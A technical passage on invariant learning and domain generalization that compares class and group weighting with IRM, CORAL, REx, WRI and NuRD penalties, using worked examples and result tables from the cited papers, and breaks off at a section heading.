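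A dataset's causal structure is not always clear. Arjovsky and colleagues describe two ways to view handwritten digits. The pixels are an effect of the digit the writer had in mind, but when annotators label an image by looking at it, the image is a cause of the label. The structure is clearer when an X-ray is paired with a biopsy result, because the tumour affects both and the biopsy does not depend on the X-ray.

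The coloured digits don't show which invariance to require either. They are generated by choosing the digit first and deriving the label from it, while Wang and Veitch describe the label as coming first. Both descriptions produce the same probabilities as long as the two labels are equally common in every environment.

### Class weights can repair or break IRM

To separate the two descriptions, Wang and Veitch changed the class proportions in a *two-bit* version of the coloured digits. The digit and the colour become features $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each feature and the label take the value +1 or −1. $X_1$ agrees with the label 75% of the time in all four training environments, while $X_2$ agrees 90%, 80%, 85% and 95% of the time. In the test environment, $X_2$ agrees only 10% of the time and the classes are balanced.

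In the label-first version, the share of examples with label +1 varies between environments, and both features depend on the label. In the feature-first version, the share with $X_1=+1$ varies in the same way, the label depends on $X_1$, and $X_2$ depends on the label. The class weights are

$$w_e(y) = \frac{P_0(y)}{P_e(y)}$$

where $P_e(y)$ is the share of class $y$ in environment $e$ and $P_0(y)$ is a common target share, here one half. The table shows the probability of label +1 when $X_1=+1$. IRM can rely on $X_1$ only if this probability is the same in every environment.

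| | Env. 1 | Env. 2 | Env. 3 | Env. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of +1 in the variable drawn first | 10% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| Label first, no weights | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Label first, class weights | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Feature first, no weights | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Feature first, class weights | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The first environment of the feature-first version shows how the weights do their damage:

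1. $X_1$ is +1 in 10% of examples. Three quarters of those have label +1, so 7.5% of all examples have $X_1=+1$ and label +1, and 2.5% have $X_1=+1$ and label −1.
2. Among the other 90%, a quarter have label +1. In total, 30% of examples have label +1 and 70% have label −1.
3. The class weights are therefore $0.5/0.3 = 1.67$ for label +1 and $0.5/0.7 = 0.71$ for label −1.
4. The two shares from step 1 become 12.5% and 1.8%, so the probability of label +1 when $X_1=+1$ rises from 0.75 to 0.88.

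The other environments have different class proportions and therefore different weights, so the probability changes by a different amount in each. Weighting also makes $X_1$ agree with the label less often, 61% of the time in the first two environments and 72% in the others, compared with 75% before.

Wang and Veitch trained IRMv1 on both versions. In the label-first version without weights, it predicted +1 only when both features were +1, a rule that is right for 42.5% of test examples. With class weights, it made almost no use of $X_2$ and reached the best possible accuracy of 75%. In the feature-first version without weights, IRMv1 used only $X_1$ and reached 75%. With class weights, it gave every input a probability of 0.5, because no informative predictor was invariant any more.

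According to Wang and Veitch, researchers who use IRM routinely balance the classes in this way, often without mentioning it. Doing so amounts to assuming that the label causes the input, although it looks like a harmless step to make training easier. Wang and Veitch applied the weights to both the risk and the penalty, and report that weighting only the penalty gave the same results in these two examples. When the features cause the label, it is therefore safer to compute the IRM penalty on unweighted data, even if class balance justifies weighting the risk.

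### Class weights can make feature matching valid

Class weights can also remove the conflict between CORAL and unequal class proportions. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* assumes that some representation has the same distribution within each class in the source and target. Each target class then contributes the same features as in the source but in a different proportion, so the target distribution must equal a weighted version of the source distribution:

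$$P_T(\Phi) = \sum_y w_y\, P_S(\Phi, Y=y), \qquad w_y = \frac{P_T(Y=y)}{P_S(Y=y)}$$

In the tumour example, the weights are $0.05/0.5 = 0.1$ for tumour and $0.95/0.5 = 1.9$ for healthy tissue. With these weights, a feature that detects tumours perfectly has the same mean and variance in both environments, and its CORAL penalty falls from 1.47 to zero.

Since the target has no labels, the paper estimates the weights from the classifier's own predictions. Let $\mathbf{C}$ be the table of how often the classifier predicts each class for each true class in the source, and $\mu$ the share of each predicted class in the target. If the errors within each class are the same in both environments and $\mathbf{C}$ is invertible, then

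$$w = \mathbf{C}^{-1}\mu$$

For instance, a classifier that is right for 90% of patches in each class will label 14% of target patches as tumour, although only 5% contain any. Solving the two equations recovers the correct weights of 0.1 and 1.9. Matrix inversion can be unstable with limited data, so the method finds the non-negative weights that best fit the equations and updates them after each pass through the data.

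The team tested this on transfer between two collections of handwritten digits. In a harder version, they kept only 30% of the source examples from half the classes. The matching penalty came from a second network that tries to tell the environments apart, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. To find out which part of the loss needed weights, the team used the true class proportions and weighted each term separately:

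| Terms with class weights | Original classes | Uneven classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 83.2% |
| Classification loss | 93.3% | 84.5% |
| Matching penalty | 95.3% | 94.4% |
| Both | 95.3% | 94.5% |

Almost all of the improvement came from weighting the penalty. With uneven classes, weights estimated from predictions raised accuracy by 9.3 points, compared with 11.2 for the true weights. All these figures are optimistic because they use the best test accuracy at any point in training. This is especially true for the unweighted method, because its accuracy declined after a few passes.

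Weighted feature matching is still weaker than class-conditional matching. In the coloured digits, the classes are balanced, so all the weights are 1 and the penalty on colour alone remains zero. The paper proves that weighted matching implies class-conditional matching if each class occupies its own region of the feature space in both environments. Colour does not meet this condition because both classes contain red and green images.

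Class weights also don't make feature matching work when the features cause the label. In the feature-first version of the two-bit example, the weights change the share of examples with $X_1=+1$ from 10% to 14% in the first environment and from 90% to 86% in the second, so $X_1$ still violates the condition. Class-conditional matching is the only one of the three conditions that class weights don't affect, because all examples of a class in one environment get the same weight.

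### Information that only some environments share

So far, each condition has applied to all training environments at once. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) argue that this becomes too strict as the number of environments grows, because each new environment adds constraints. They prove that if the best representation matches exactly within each class, adding environments may reduce but can never increase the information it contains about the label.

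The theorem applies to both useful and spurious information. Removing colour from the coloured digits also reduces the information about the training labels, but that loss is intended. Nguyen and colleagues therefore give an example in which the lost information is useful. In environments 1 and 2, a feature $X_1$ equals the label and $X_2$ is noise; in environments 3 and 4, the roles are swapped. They argue that any representation that matches across all four environments must suppress at least one feature, while separate representations for each pair of environments could keep both.

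The example is less decisive than it looks. If the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the sum $X_1+X_2$ has the same distribution within each class in all four environments, and a classifier that uses it can be right 75% of the time. Separate representations would allow perfect accuracy only if the model could identify which pair of environments an input came from, and it cannot, because the inputs have the same distribution in all four. Using different features for different environments helps only if the input also contains information about its environment.

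Their remedy is a *mixture of experts*, a network with several parallel parts and a router that decides how much each part contributes. It works as follows:

1. A shared network processes the input, and the router gives each of six experts a share of between 0 and 1.
2. Each expert computes its own features, and the final classifier uses their average, weighted by these shares.
3. For each expert, class and pair of environments, a penalty compares the distributions of the expert's features. It counts for more when the router relies heavily on that expert for that class in both environments.
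4. Further terms encourage the router to make clear choices and to use all the experts, and encourage the experts to learn different features.

The selection in step 3 is quite soft. The formula multiplies two values that are never below 0.5, so every comparison keeps a weight of at least 0.25 even if the router never uses the expert for that class.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of adding environments by training on coloured, rotated digits from 3 to 17 environments, keeping the total number of training images fixed. Colour was uninformative in the test environment. With the weakest CORAL penalty, test accuracy peaked at 72.0% and fell to 69.4% with 17 environments. With the strongest, it peaked at 67.7% and fell to 59.8%. The mixture of experts peaked at 75.3%, about the maximum that the 25% label noise allows, and fell to 73.5%. With more environments, each supplied fewer images,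 which may explain some of the decline. But the drop was larger with stronger penalties on the same data, so the matching itself probably contributed.

A second experiment compared ways of choosing what to match, using the same architecture on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches:

| What the penalty matches | Accuracy in unseen styles |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% |
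| All pairs of environments | 87.1% |
| Randomly chosen pairs | 87.0% |
| Pairs weighted by the router | 89.0% |
| Pairs weighted by the router, with the terms for clear and balanced routing | 90.9% |

Matching everything lowered accuracy by 2 points, which supports the objection to requiring one invariance everywhere. The evidence for the remedy is weaker, because matching the router's choices was no better than matching nothing until the routing terms were added. The table has no model with the routing terms but without matching, so readers can't tell from it how much of the final gain comes from matching. The full method also took about six times as long to train as another mixture of experts with the same base network, mainly because of the distance it uses to compare distributions. With maximum mean discrepancy instead, training took about twice as long as that baseline, but accuracy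 on PACS was 89.3%, almost the same as with no matching.

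## What a penalty can do that weights cannot

Enforcing any of these conditions requires a penalty. Finding weights that make ordinary training ignore the spurious feature would be simpler, but such weights may not exist when the data are divided only into environments.

### No mixture of environments removes the colour

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a limit on robust learning, which minimises the risk of the worst environment:

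$$\min_f \max_e \big(R^e(f) - r_e\big)$$

The constants $r_e$ are optional baselines that keep a noisy environment from dominating. With all of them at zero, this is Group DRO with environments in place of groups. Under standard regularity conditions, a solution is also a stationary point of a weighted sum $\sum_e \lambda_e R^e(f)$ with no negative weights. The proof has three steps:

1. Rewrite the problem as minimising a number $M$, subject to $R^e(f) - r_e \le M$ for every environment.
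2. Give each constraint a multiplier $\lambda_e \ge 0$ and combine everything into one expression, $M + \sum_e \lambda_e (R^e(f) - r_e - M)$.
3. At the solution, the gradient of this expression with respect to the model is zero. Only the risks depend on the model, so the gradient of $\sum_e \lambda_e R^e(f)$ is zero too.

Setting the derivative with respect to $M$ to zero also makes the multipliers add up to 1. The weighted sum is therefore the risk on some mixture of the training environments, and if the risks are convex, the solution is the best predictor for that mixture. The baselines affect the mixture's weights but cannot make any of them negative.

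In the coloured digits, colour agrees with the label between 80% and 90% of the time in every mixture of the two training environments, while the digit agrees only 75% of the time. For a red 3, the best predictor gives label 1 a probability between 0.57 and 0.75, depending on the mixture, so it always predicts the label that matches the colour. Minimising the worst environment's risk puts all the weight on the first environment, where colour agrees 80% of the time, and gives 0.57.

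The three-variable regression has the same problem. Every mixture of its two noise levels, 10 and 20, gives the spurious input $X_2$ a coefficient between 0.909 and 0.952, never close to zero. Arjovsky and colleagues call this the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, because robust learning prepares a model for noise levels between those in training, while IRM can prepare it for levels outside that range.

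### Extrapolating with negative weights

Weights of 4 and −3 also add up to 1, but they move the coloured digits outside this range. Colour then agrees with the label $4 \times 80\% - 3 \times 90\% = 50\%$ of the time, while the digit still agrees 75% of the time. Colour now carries no information about the label, so the best predictor uses only the digit. Weights of 8 and −7 give colour an agreement of 10%, the same as in the test environment.

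The table gives the cross-entropy risks of four predictors. The last two columns follow from the two training risks alone.

| Predictor | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Weights 4 and −3 | Weights 8 and −7 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and colour, best on pooled data | 0.423 | 0.286 | 0.834 | 1.381 |
| Digit and colour, best in environment 1 | 0.415 | 0.308 | 0.738 | 1.169 |
| Colour only | 0.509 | 0.336 | 1.030 | 1.724 |
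| Digit only | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 |

A negative weight acts as a penalty, as rearranging the terms shows:

$$4R_1 - 3R_2 = R_1 + 3(R_1 - R_2)$$

The right side is the risk in the first environment plus three times the gap between the two risks. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, built a method on this idea, called REx. Its minimax version extends Group DRO by allowing weights as low as a chosen number $\lambda_{\min}$. For $m$ environments, the objective is

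$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1\\ \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{\min}}} \sum_e \lambda_e R_e(f) \;=\; (1 - m\lambda_{\min})\max_e R_e(f) + \lambda_{\min}\sum_e R_e(f)$$

Setting $\lambda_{\min} = 0$ gives Group DRO. With two environments and $\lambda_{\min} = -3$, the environment with the higher risk gets a weight of 4 and the other gets −3. On the coloured digits, the digit-only predictor is then the exact optimum, because no predictor can have a risk below 0.562 when colour is uninformative, and the digit-only predictor has that risk under every choice of weights.

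The simpler version, V-REx, penalises the variance of the risks:

$$\min_f \; \sum_e R_e(f) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f), \dots, R_m(f)\big)$$

The variance squares the gap between risks, so the best predictor still uses a little colour at any finite $\beta$, as it does with the IRM penalty. Krueger and colleagues nevertheless found V-REx more stable and more effective in practice, probably because its gradients change more smoothly.

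Both versions can raise the risk in the easier environment. With non-negative weights, a higher risk in one environment never lowers the loss by itself. In the table, switching from the best pooled predictor to the digit-only one nearly doubles the risk in environment 2, from 0.286 to 0.562.

Negative weights can also imply impossible data. Reversing the weights to −3 and 4 would make colour agree with the label 120% of the time and disagree −20% of the time. The objective is still easy to compute but may not be convex, even if the original risks are.

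On the coloured digits with reversed colours, Group DRO over the two environments reached 22.3% accuracy, little better than ERM's 17.1%. Minimax REx reached 66.1% and V-REx 68.7%, close to IRM's 66.9%. Krueger and colleagues took their settings from the IRM experiments, and some of these results depended on tuning with test data. On the DomainBed benchmark suite, where they chose settings using only training environments, V-REx averaged 52.1% across the three coloured-digit environments and ERM 52.0%.

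REx assumes that the correct predictor has the same risk in every environment, which is false if some environments are noisier than others. In the three-variable regression, the correct predictor has a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Using $X_2$ itself as the prediction gives an error of 1 in both, so the variance penalty favours the spurious predictor. REx therefore performed poorly on the versions of this problem where the target's noise varied, although it could handle hidden common causes and mixed inputs.

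If the noise is constant, equal risks can identify the causes. For linear models, Krueger and colleagues proved that three different interventions on each input are enough. If a predictor has the wrong coefficient for an input, setting that input to a value $x$ changes the risk by a quadratic function of $x$. At most two values of $x$ can give the same risk, so the risks under three different interventions cannot all be equal.

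REx has an advantage over IRM when the mix of inputs also changes. Krueger and colleagues made three versions of the coloured digits in which the classes, the digits or the shades of colour were unevenly distributed across environments, and V-REx beat IRM in all three. They also tried 340 random settings for each level of imbalance. At some severe levels, IRM never exceeded 50% accuracy, and V-REx did so with only 2.0% to 23.7% of settings.

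### What balanced groups leave for a penalty

Knowing the groups removes the need for negative weights. Colour labels separate images whose colour agrees with the label from those whose colour conflicts with it. Agreement is 100% in the first set and 0% in the second, so positive weights can produce any overall agreement in between, including 50%. Group balancing produces 50%, which with unlimited data leaves nothing for a penalty to remove from the coloured digits.

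Balancing does not always solve the problem, even with unlimited data. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, studied inputs that mix the label $y$ with a spurious attribute $z$. In their example, $y$ has a standard normal distribution and

$$z = a\,y + N(0,0.5), \qquad x_1 = y - z + N(0,1.5), \qquad x_2 = y + z + N(0,0.5)$$

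The number $a$ sets the link between attribute and label. It is 1 in training and can take any value in testing. Weighting can make $z$ independent of $y$, but the best predictor on the weighted data is then $0.298x_1 + 0.383x_2$. It relies more on $x_2$ because $x_2$ is less noisy, so the two contributions of $z$ do not cancel and the prediction still contains $0.085z$. The sum $x_1 + x_2$, by contrast, equals $2y$ plus noise and does not depend on $z$ at all. The mean squared errors are:

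| Predictor | $a = 1$ (training) | $a = -1$ | $a = -8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the original training data | 0.18 | 0.78 | 8.84 |
| Best on the weighted data | 0.26 | 0.37 | 1.21 |
| Best using only $x_1 + x_2$ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Always 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Weighting recovers most of the lost performance at $a=-1$, but under a more extreme shift the weighted predictor is worse than one that ignores the input. Puli and colleagues measure performance by log-likelihood, which also penalises overconfidence. At $a=-1$, the predictor trained on the original data is already worse by this measure than one that ignores the input.

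Their remedy is to require that, on the balanced data, the attribute $z$ gives no further information about the label $y$ once the representation $r(x)$ is known. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ satisfies this condition, but the pair $(x_1, x_2)$ does not, because also knowing $z$ would help to predict $y$ from the pair.

Puli and colleagues proved that a predictor based on such a representation does at least as well as one that ignores the input, whatever the link between attribute and label. Among these representations, the one with the most information about the label is best for every link. They assumed that only this link changes and that the distribution of inputs for a given label and attribute stays the same.

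Their method, nuisance-randomised distillation (NuRD), has two steps:

1. Train a model to predict the label from the attribute alone, and weight each example by $p(y)/p(y \mid z)$. Alternatively, train a generative model and use it to create inputs for independently drawn labels and attributes.
2. Train a representation and classifier on the balanced data, with a penalty on any information that the attribute still gives about the label once the representation is known.

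The attribute does not have to be a simple category. When predicting pneumonia from chest X-rays, Puli and colleagues used the parts of the image outside the lungs as the attribute.

In the coloured digits, the image shows its colour exactly, so a separate colour label adds no information. The whole image therefore already meets the condition. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) describes this as a case where the weighted loss has NuRD's guarantees without a further constraint on the representation.

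### The case for a penalty with limited data

Weights that are correct on average can still give unreliable results when they depend on a few examples. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, argue that a penalty can reduce this problem. For a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $v$, each with two values, they use the weights

$$u(y,v) = \frac{P(y)\,P(v)}{P(y,v)}$$

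These weights make label and attribute independent but, unlike equal group weights, keep the original proportions of each. They work only if every combination of label and attribute occurs in the training data.

In one of their experiments, models predicted pneumonia from chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the possible shortcut. The team removed many healthy women from the training data, so that 90% of the remaining women had pneumonia, compared with 10% of the men. Pneumonia cases made up 30% of the data overall. The weights follow from these figures:

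| Group | Share of data | Weight per example |
|---|---|---|
| Women with pneumonia | 22.5% | 0.33 |
| Women without pneumonia | 2.5% | 7.00 |
| Men with pneumonia | 7.5% | 3.00 |
| Men without pneumonia | 67.5% | 0.78 |

The effective sample size, $(\sum_i u_i)^2 / \sum_i u_i^2$, is a common measure of how much weighting increases the noise in an average. Here it is 43% of the number of images, so an average with these weights is roughly as noisy as an unweighted one over fewer than half as many images.

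After weighting, sex tells a model nothing about pneumonia, and features that depend only on the disease have the same distribution for women and men. Makar and colleagues add a penalty on any difference:

$$\min_{h,\phi}\; \sum_i u_i\,\ell\big(h(\phi(x_i)), y_i\big) \;+\; \alpha\,\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(P^u_{\phi \mid v=0},\, P^u_{\phi \mid v=1}\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the representation, $h$ is the classifier, and MMD is maximum mean discrepancy. The superscript $u$ means that the feature distributions use the same weights as the loss. Without these weights, the penalty would also discourage features of pneumonia itself, because the disease is more common among the women in the data.

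For a linear model with coefficients $w$, let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average inputs for the two attribute values. Keeping the MMD below $\tau$ limits the part of $w$ that points along $\Delta$ to at most $\tau/\|\Delta\|$. The model can then fit fewer chance patterns in that direction. Makar and colleagues compared upper bounds on Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random labels:

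$$\text{L2 penalty only: } \frac{A\sqrt{B_\parallel^2 + B_\perp^2}}{\sqrt n} \qquad\quad \text{with MMD penalty: } \frac{A B_\parallel + \tau B_\perp/\|\Delta\|}{\sqrt n}$$

The number $A$ limits the size of the coefficients, $B_\perp$ the size of the inputs along $\Delta$, and $B_\parallel$ their size in all other directions. If $\tau = 0$ and $B_\perp = B_\parallel$, the penalty lowers the bound as much as doubling the number of examples would. If $B_\perp = 3B_\parallel$, it lowers the bound as much as having ten times as many examples would. These figures compare upper bounds, so the real benefit may be smaller, but they suggest that a penalty helps most when the background is prominent. The best predictor on the weighted data already satisfies the constraint.

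The penalty also limits how much the risk can rise when the correlation between label and attribute changes. If the label is a function of the representation, the loss is suitably smooth, and the MMD is at most $\tau$, then the risk under any such correlation exceeds the risk on balanced data by less than $2\tau$.

Makar and colleagues tested this with photographs of gulls and warblers on water and land backgrounds, averaging over 20 simulations. The penalty improved results even when background and bird were unrelated in training, so its benefit does not come only from removing a shortcut. When background and bird agreed 90% of the time, the weighted loss with the weighted penalty worked best, especially under large shifts. Models with an unweighted penalty did worse.

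The X-ray results are averages over five simulations. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. In the shifted test data, sex and pneumonia were unrelated.

| Training method | AUROC, shifted | AUROC, same as training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Weighted loss | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Matching penalty, no weights | 0.70 | 0.75 |
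| Matching within each class, no weights | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| REx | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Weighted loss and weighted penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Under the shift, weights raised the AUROC by 0.07, and adding the penalty raised it by a further 0.06. The penalty may not account for all of the second gain, because Makar and colleagues also chose settings differently for the two weighted methods. For the penalised model, they first rejected settings that left a statistically significant difference between the feature distributions on validation data. Matching the distributions within each class is also valid here, but they suspect that small batches made it unreliable.

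### Weights inside the penalty

Weights can also correct a penalty that would otherwise reject the right predictor. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) starts from a weakness of REx that appears when some inputs are harder to classify than others. Suppose easy digits have 10% label noise and hard digits 40%, and hard digits make up 20% of one environment and 80% of another. The best digit-only predictor then has a risk of 0.395 in the first environment and 0.603 in the second, so REx penalises it.

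The proposed method, WRI, weights each example by how common its invariant features are in the *other* environment:

$$R^{i,j}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P^i}\big[\,p_j(X_{\text{inv}})\,\ell(f(X),Y)\,\big]$$

In the example, easy digits have a total weight of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ in the first environment and $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ in the second. Hard digits also have 0.16 in both. The two weighted risks are therefore equal, at 0.160. WRI adds the squared differences between these risks to an ordinary, unweighted loss:

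$$\min_f\; \sum_e R^e(f) + \lambda \sum_{i \ne j}\big(R^{i,j}(f) - R^{j,i}(f)\big)^2$$

Wong and colleagues proved that a linear regression model whose weighted risks are equal across environments cannot use spurious features, provided there are more environments than spurious dimensions and the environments differ enough. The weights must depend only on the invariant features, because weights based on the whole input can break an invariance, as class weights can.

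This is circular in practice, because the model still has to find the invariant features. WRI therefore alternates between estimating how common the current features are in each environment and updating the predictor with those estimates fixed. An extra term encourages the feature distributions to overlap, since the penalty would be zero without any overlap. The alternating procedure is not guaranteed to converge.

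Wong and colleagues tested the method on coloured digits with different noise levels for different digits. They first computed the penalties on a simplified version with only two features. When the mix of digits changed between environments, V-REx gave the digit-only predictor a penalty of 0.0011 and the colour-only predictor 0.0004, the wrong order. The WRI penalties were 0 and 0.0008. Accuracies on the images were:

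| Method | Same mix of digits | Different mix of digits |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| IRM | 67.2% | 61.3% |
| V-REx | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| WRI | 75.1% | 74.7% |

On five DomainBed image datasets, the gain was much smaller, with WRI averaging 62.5%, ERM 62.0%, V-REx 61.0% and IRM 60.1%. The team trained these models on fixed features from an ERM network. In all these experiments, they selected models using validation data from the test environment, which would not be available in practice.

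Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts*, put the same weights in both the loss and the penalty. Their method, ECTR, trains a second network to give difficult examples more weight. These weights add up to 1 within each environment, so no environment gains influence at another's expense. For weights $\pi$, the risk in environment $e$ is

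$$R_e^\pi(w) = \sum_{i} \pi(i \mid e)\,\ell\big(w f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $w$ is a dummy classifier fixed at 1, as in IRMv1. With $E$ environments, the predictor minimises the following objective while the second network maximises it:

$$\frac1E\sum_e\Big(R_e^\pi(1) + \lambda\,\big|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}R_e^\pi(w)\big| - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid e)\,\|\,\text{uniform}\big)\Big)$$

The middle term is a version of the IRM penalty with an absolute value instead of a square. The KL term measures how far the weights are from equal and keeps them from concentrating on a few examples. Without the IRM penalty, the best weights would be proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\beta}$. An example with a loss of 2.0 would then count 6 times as much as one with a loss of 0.2 at $\beta = 1$, and 37 times as much at $\beta = 0.5$.

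Wang, Zhong and colleagues tested the design on synthetic data where an invariant feature agrees with the label 80% of the time. In the hardest version, a spurious feature agreed 99.9% and 90% of the time in the two training environments but only 20% and 0.1% in testing, and the features were also noisier in testing. Worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs, were:

| Version of ECTR | Easy | Medium | Hard |
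|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights in loss and penalty | 73.6% | 70.5% | 68.4% |
| Weights in the loss only | 70.3% | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Weights not normalised within environments | 72.5% | 68.3% | 64.1% |
| No limit on concentration | 72.2% | 68.4% | 63.0% |

Using the loss weights in the penalty as well raised accuracy by 3 to 8 points, but it also changed the weights. In the hard setting, the effective sample size was 70% of the data with shared weights and 8% with weights in the loss only. Some of the gain may therefore come from less concentrated weights. The comparison also lacks a version without the penalty and a version with equal weights, so it does not show how much the penalty and the weighting each contribute in total.

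### Penalties on balanced batches

A more direct comparison is to balance the training batches and then add different penalties. Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*, did this without labels for the spurious attribute. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a generative model on the training environments to infer hidden variables that affect the input and may be correlated with the label.
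2. For each example, use these variables to estimate the probability of every label in its environment.
3. Match the example with others that have different labels but similar probabilities.
4. Train on batches made up of these matched examples.

In the coloured digits, matching should pair a red image of one label with a red image of the other. Exact matches across all labels would make the label independent of the hidden variables, while poor matches leave some correlation between them.

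Wang, Saxon and colleagues tested four training methods with both random and balanced batches, keeping other settings the same. The table shows accuracy on reversed colours and average accuracy on the other six DomainBed datasets, with models selected on training environments.

| Method | Reversed colours, random | Reversed colours, balanced | Other six, random | Other six, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
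| ERM | 10.0% | 37.6% | 69.1% | 69.6% |
| IRM | 10.2% | 31.1% | 67.6% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 10.0% | 17.0% | 66.9% | 68.5% |
| CORAL | 9.9% | 57.2% | 70.1% | 70.2% |

On reversed colours, no penalty helped without balancing. Balancing alone added about 28 points to ERM, and CORAL added another 20, while IRM and Group DRO lowered the result. Averaged over all seven datasets, balancing improved CORAL by 2.2 points and the other methods by 1.6. But almost all of CORAL's improvement came from the coloured digits, and it gained only 0.1 points on the other six datasets.

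CORAL's large gain on the coloured digits is hard to explain, because its penalty on a colour feature should be zero with or without balancing. Wang, Saxon and colleagues suggest that CORAL works well because balancing also brings the environments closer together, but they did not test this. The ranking also depends on model selection. When the validation data came from the test environment, balanced batches gave 69.7% with IRM and 60.5% with CORAL, although the IRM result varied widely between runs.

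The balancing was probably incomplete, since ERM's 37.6% is far below the 75% attainable from the digit alone. In theory, the method needs many combinations of label and environment to recover the hidden variables, and this task has only four in training. In a version with ten labels and ten colours, balancing raised ERM from 14.3% to 69.8%. Adding CORAL then gained only 0.3 points, and adding IRM lowered accuracy by 6 points.

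## Training and tuning with both weights and a penalty

On the same balanced batches, Wang, Saxon and colleagues found CORAL ahead of IRM with one kind of validation data and behind it with another. A method's score therefore depends on how researchers choose λ and the stopping point, as well as on the loss. A full run looks like this:

```
label every example with its environment and, if known, its group
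for each penalty weight λ in the grid:
    for each training step t:
        draw a few environments, all with equal probability
        draw the same number of examples from each
        risk    = weighted average of the examples' losses
        penalty = CORAL or IRM penalty on the drawn environments
        update the model to reduce  risk + λ(t) × penalty
    after each pass through the data:
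        score the model on validation data and save the best version
keep the λ whose saved version has the best validation score
```

Writing λ(t) instead of λ allows the penalty to start late, which matters for IRM.

Equal sampling already gives every environment the same weight, so multiplying the losses by environment weights would correct the imbalance twice. Weights that also balance groups or classes should be based on their shares in the sampled data, not in the original dataset.

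### The WILDS recipe

In the WILDS benchmark, whose code is public, Koh and colleagues add both the IRM and CORAL penalties to a loss that weights environments equally. This weighting can have a large effect on its own. For example, the camera-trap task has 129,809 training images from 243 cameras. When cameras are sampled equally, each image from a camera with only ten images counts 53 times as much as under ERM.

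A comparison with plain ERM changes both the weights and the penalty. To isolate the penalty's effect, researchers also need a model trained with the same sampling and λ = 0. Alternatively, users can switch off equal sampling with a single parameter, as WILDS's *get started* guide explains.

Some tasks don't use the default of eight examples per environment. A copy of the WILDS settings in Meerkat, a data-handling library, implies 16 examples per hospital for tumour detection, four per group for CivilComments and three per code repository for code completion. A covariance matrix estimated from four examples has rank at most 3, however many features there are. Each camera-trap batch covers two cameras, so in 12 passes through the data, CORAL compares each of the 29,403 pairs of cameras only about three times.

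Koh and colleagues tuned the learning rate and L2 penalty for ERM first, then kept those values and searched only over λ:

| | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Values of λ tried | 0.1, 1, 10 | 1, 10, 100, 1000 |
| Default λ in the copied settings | 0.1 for four datasets, 1 for two, 10 for two | 1 for all eight |

Reusing the hyperparameters chosen for ERM saves a lot of computation. For tumour detection, the ERM search covered nine combinations, so a joint search with four values of λ would have needed 36. But a learning rate that suits ERM may not suit a loss dominated by a penalty.

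The IRM defaults all use the lowest λ in the grid, which is 1. When the best value is at the edge of a grid, the usual next step is to extend the grid, and here the best λ could be below 1 or even zero. On the coloured digits, λ had to exceed about 62 to favour the digit-only predictor. Penalty scales differ between datasets, but a λ of 1 may have had little effect on these models.

### When the penalty's groups contain the label

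Groups that work well for weighting can be wrong for a penalty. For CivilComments, Koh and colleagues divided the comments into four groups by whether they were toxic and whether they mentioned Black identity. The settings in Meerkat confirm this division. Sampling these groups equally makes sense because it removes the link between mentioning Black identity and the toxicity label.

With two toxic and two non-toxic groups, however, CORAL compares all six pairs, four of which match a toxic group with a non-toxic one. Matching features across these four pairs removes the information the classifier needs. Suppose a feature is 1 for toxic comments and −1 for others. Each of the four pairs has a squared difference in means of 4, so the average over all six is 2.67. With λ = 10, this perfectly predictive feature adds 26.7 to the loss, while a constant feature adds nothing.

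As before, a network can avoid most of this penalty by shrinking its features. Dividing them by 100 cuts the penalty to less than 0.0003. That may be why the CORAL model still reached a worst-group accuracy close to that of equal sampling alone.

Koh and colleagues concluded that neither penalty had much effect, and said that their search had chosen the lowest penalty weights, 10 for CORAL and 1 for IRM. But 10 is the highest value in the CORAL grid they list, so if that grid is right, the search chose the strongest CORAL penalty available.

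IRM's original condition has a similar problem. The best classifier for a group of toxic comments always predicts "toxic", while the best one for a non-toxic group never does, so no classifier is best for both. The IRMv1 penalty can be zero despite this conflict because it depends only on whether rescaling the logits would reduce the risk. If the coloured digits are split into four groups by label and colour, the digit-only predictor is 75% accurate and 75% confident in each group, so its IRMv1 penalty is zero. This works only because the digit is equally reliable for both labels. Otherwise, the penalty would discourage its use.

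The solution is to define the groups for the loss separately from the groups for the penalty. The loss can use all four groups, while the penalty uses class-conditional matching, comparing comments that mention Black identity with comments that don't, first among toxic comments and then among non-toxic ones.

### When environments are small

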